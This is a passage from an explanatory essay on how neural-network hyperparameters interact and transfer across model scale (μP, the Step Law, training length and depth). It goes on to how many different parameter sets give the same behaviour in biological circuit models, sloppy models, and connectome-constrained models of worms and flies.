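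Sohl-Dickstein warns that the best settings are usually near the edge of instability, so an automatic tuner that looks for them may run into the jagged part. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, saw this happen when they gave different parts of a 50-million-parameter language model their own learning rates. Training failed along irregular cliffs whose position depended on several learning rates at once. When random search used wide ranges, every run failed, and when it used narrow ones, it missed the best settings.

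Inside the cliffs, however, the researchers found almost no false peaks, which are settings that every small change makes worse even though better settings exist elsewhere. They could start from settings that worked, try small changes, and keep any that helped. Interactions mostly did not defeat this kind of search here, although the tuning argument relies on them doing so.

The settings for different layers also interacted less than they might have. Mlodozeniec and colleagues gave each type of component one multiplier and each layer another, then multiplied the two. With 10 types and 20 layers, this takes 30 numbers instead of 200. When they continued the search and let every learning rate vary separately, they found virtually no improvement, though they admit that such a large search could have missed one.

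### Copying settings from a small network

Designers can avoid tuning a large network if they can work out its best settings from a small one, but copying the small network's settings unchanged usually fails. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) widened a simple image classifier from 256 units per layer to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten. The large network performed very badly when trained with the small one's best learning rate.

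A sum of random numbers has the same problem. Suppose someone adds up n numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and multiplies the total by c. The total is typically about √n in size. If c = 0.2 works best when n is 100, the ideal result has a typical size of 2. With 10,000 numbers, the same c gives a typical size of 20, ten times the ideal. Writing c as α/√n solves this. The best α is then 2 in both cases, which gives c = 0.02 for 10,000 numbers.

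Maximal update parametrization, or μP, does something similar for a neural network. It rescales the hyperparameters so that a training step changes each layer's output by an amount that doesn't depend on the network's width n, the number of units in a layer. Most units add up inputs from all n units in the previous layer. A training step tends to shift the n weights on these inputs in ways that reinforce one another, so their combined effect grows with n. For the update methods that language models normally use, μP therefore divides the learning rate of these weights by n. The embedding layer, which converts each token into a list of numbers, looks up a single row of weights rather than summing over n inputs, so its learning rate stays the same. μP also gives the output layer smaller starting weights.

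Designers can then tune a narrow version of the network and use the same settings for the wide one. With μP, the best learning rate for the image classifier at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192.

Yang and colleagues then tried the method on language models. They tested 256 combinations of settings on a model with about 13 million parameters and used the best to train BERT-large, which has 350 million. The result was better than the published one, and the search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. When they copied the settings without μP, training diverged. They also tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. That search took only 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model did better than the original model of that size and about as well as one twice as big. Part of the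 gain may have come from the new model's different form of attention and more precise arithmetic.

The method does not cover every hyperparameter. Yang and colleagues did not expect it to work for dropout and weight decay, which help prevent a network from memorising its training data, because the right amount of each depends on the amount of data as well as the network's size.

They also pointed out that their success is puzzling, because the small network must be large enough to have the same best settings as the large one, yet it can't already compute the same function, or nobody would need to train the large one. They suggested that the best settings are a "coarse" variable, which changes little once the network reaches a modest width, while the network's function is a fine detail that keeps changing. Tuning a small network is therefore a successful coarse-graining, because it predicts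 how to train the large network but not what the large network will be able to do.

Nobody fully understands why the method works so well. The theory assumes a very wide network and few training steps, but real training runs have many steps relative to the width. Kalra and Barkeshli identified four differences between μP and a standard set-up and tested all 16 combinations. Nearly all the benefit came from the learning rate of the embedding layer. The standard set-up reduced this rate as the network got wider, so the embedding layer learned too slowly and training became unstable. Raising that one rate made the standard set-up transfer about as well as μP.

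*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that, in longer runs, learning rates transfer well only if μP's rescaling does not change the strength of weight decay. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) adds that μP doesn't guarantee useful transfer, which also depends on the data, the architecture and the training method. Designers can use learning rate transfer without a complete explanation of it, but they can't be sure when it will fail.

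### Formulas for the best settings

Researchers can also fit a formula to the best settings of many small models, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the learning rate. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, did this for both the learning rate η and the batch size B, which is the number of tokens the model processes before each update:

η = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

B = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

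N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, but N excludes the embedding layer. Li and colleagues call this formula the Step Law. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, it gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. They kept this case out of the fit and tested the prediction by training 120 models of that size with different settings. The Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.09% above the lowest they found, compared with 0.4% to 1% for settings from earlier formulas.

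Making up even a 1% difference in loss takes much more training text. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a model of this size would need about a quarter more text if its loss were 0.9% too high, and about 2% more if it were 0.09% too high.

The Step Law also held when Li and colleagues changed the network's proportions or trained it on text that was more than half computer code. But they trained 3,700 models to establish it, using nearly a million hours of processor time, and the formula covers only two hyperparameters. The tuning argument is right that somebody has to do a lot of searching, but once researchers have found a formula that works, other designers can use it without repeating the search. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) trains a model on the records of past runs to predict the loss for any settings, so nobody has to choose the form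 of the formula in advance.

### Longer and deeper training runs

The rules differ much more on how to adjust the learning rate for a longer training run. If the batch size stays the same, Mlodozeniec and colleagues divide the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the run is lengthened. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, divide by the cube root, as does *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026). For a run eight times as long, the first rule reduces the learning rate to 35% of its original value and the second to 50%.

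The Step Law, by contrast, raises the learning rate as the amount of text grows. For eight times as much text, it multiplies the batch size by 3.3 and the learning rate by 1.9. With the same increase in batch size, Mlodozeniec and colleagues' rule multiplies the learning rate by 0.64, so the two recommendations differ by a factor of three. One likely reason is that Mlodozeniec and colleagues adjust weight decay and other settings along with the learning rate, while Li and colleagues keep those settings fixed. Each rule may work with its own settings, but a designer who combined parts of both could end up with a poor learning rate.

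*Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) explains why training length is harder to handle than width. With a fixed number of steps, widening a network brings it closer to a single limiting case, but lengthening the run changes that limiting case. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a related difficulty when they tested 4,842 schedules for lowering the learning rate during training. The best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one, so choosing the best setting at each stage would give a worse result than planning for the full length.

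Whether settings transfer across depth is also partly unsettled. Shigida and colleagues studied the normalized transformer, which rescales its internal values to a fixed size. They found that the original design's best learning rate did not transfer across width or training length. After they changed how several settings scale, it transferred across both, and also across depth, although they note that researchers disagree about which ways of scaling depth allow this. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that μP settings from a 12-layer image model worked well in wider networks of similar depth but left a much deeper one undertrained.

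Many of these tests are also limited in scale. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) extends transfer to a mixed design with up to 1.88 billion parameters, but it checks large models, full-length training and repeated runs with different seeds only separately. Mlodozeniec and colleagues transferred their separate learning rates and other settings from a small model to one that took more than 400 times as much computation to train. Training the larger model with these settings was only about 1.3 times as fast as with one shared value for each setting, compared with 2.3 times for the small model.

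Good settings for artificial networks can be rare, but designers can often predict the most important ones, at least when they scale up a network they already know. They have much less information to guide them when they change the architecture, as the normalized transformer shows.

### One rhythm from many circuits

Small changes to a neuron can alter how it fires. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder tested whether animals therefore need very precise settings. They simulated the circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Their model has three cells, joined by seven connections, that fire one after another in a repeating cycle. They combined several versions of each cell with five or six strengths for each connection, making about 20 million circuits, and ran them all.

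About 2% of the circuits produced a rhythm within the range that biologists had measured in real animals. These circuits could behave almost identically despite very different connection strengths and cell properties. At that rate, random guessing would find a working circuit in about 50 trials. However, the researchers had already chosen cell models that resembled the real cells, and choosing every cell property at random would have succeeded less often.

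Even when many combinations of parameters work, changing one parameter may require changing another. Suppose that a circuit works whenever the product of two settings is 4. Then 1 and 4 work, and so do 4 and 1, but averaging the two pairs gives 2.5 and 2.5, whose product is 6.25. Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues found the same problem in a model neuron in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (2002). They averaged the settings of many versions that fired one spike in each burst, and the resulting neuron fired three. Biologists who measure parameters in different animals and combine the averages may therefore build a model that behaves unlike any of those animals' neurons.

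### Sloppy models

Physicists call a model sloppy if its behaviour depends strongly on a few combinations of its parameters and hardly at all on the rest. In the example with two settings, the behaviour depends only on their product, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. Doubling both quadruples the product.

With more parameters, researchers can find the important combinations by looking at how the error grows around the best fit. Close to that point, the extra error is approximately

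½(λ₁u₁² + λ₂u₂² + λ₃u₃² + …)

Each u measures how far one combination of parameters has moved from its best value, and each λ measures how strongly the model responds to that combination. For a given error, a combination can move by an amount proportional to 1/√λ. If one λ is a million times as large as another, the combination with the smaller λ can move 1,000 times as far.

In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 published models of biological processes, mostly inside cells. All were sloppy, with values of λ spread fairly evenly over many powers of ten. Fitting such a model to data may leave most individual parameters very uncertain and still give accurate predictions, because the data constrain the combinations of parameters that matter most to the predictions. Measuring the parameters one at a time can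 work less well, because small errors in each may add up to a large error in an important combination.

These models describe chemistry more than nervous systems, but Prinz and colleagues' results show a similar pattern, as does the low effective number of hyperparameters in neural networks. Lourie and colleagues use the same mathematics to define that number as a count of the combinations that affect the loss. Which combinations matter also depends on the behaviour being tested. Two circuits that produce the same rhythm under normal conditions may respond differently to heat or a drug, so a setting that seems unimportant in one test may be crucial in another.

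### Wiring without behaviour

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how little we can learn from a wiring diagram when the other parameters are missing. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of its nervous system, which has 302 neurons and about 5,000 chemical synapses (junctions where one neuron releases a signal to another). Forty years later, nobody can derive the worm's full behaviour from that map.

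The obstacle is missing knowledge of the parts rather than computing power, since an ordinary computer can easily simulate 302 simple neurons. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or how each neuron responds to its inputs, and it doesn't reliably show whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours. Even if this last property were the only unknown, there would be 2³⁰² possible combinations, or about 10⁹¹.

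The map also leaves out some of the ways neurons communicate. Francesco Randi and colleagues, in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. A model that omits these signals has the wrong structure, and no choice of connection strengths could fully correct it.

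Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly's visual system. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the measured wiring of 64 cell types that help the fly see motion. They did not know the properties of the cells or the strength of individual synapses, so they left these as 734 free parameters. They used gradient descent to train the network to detect motion in video, without fitting it to recordings from flies. The activity of its cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

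This worked because the researchers knew what the circuit does as well as how it is wired, so they had a loss to minimise. They could also assume that cells of the same type have the same properties, which kept the number of parameters small. Sparse wiring helped too, because each missing connection rules out many possible solutions. The worm's nervous system is harder to model this way because the same 302 neurons control feeding, movement, egg-laying and much else, and nobody has a single task that represents all of these functions.

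Even knowing a network's task may not be enough to determine its parameters. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar tested this in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025) with pairs of artificial networks. A "teacher" network stood for a real brain, and a "student" network had the same wiring but started with different values for the properties of its neurons. After they trained the student to produce the teacher's output, it often did so, but its neurons behaved quite differently from the teacher's. As in the three-cell circuit, different settings gave the same result.

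Training the student to match recordings from a small number of the teacher's neurons often removed the ambiguity. The student then also predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory can also help identify which neurons would be most informative to record. Reproducing a brain from its wiring would therefore require recordings too, but perhaps from only a small fraction of its neurons.
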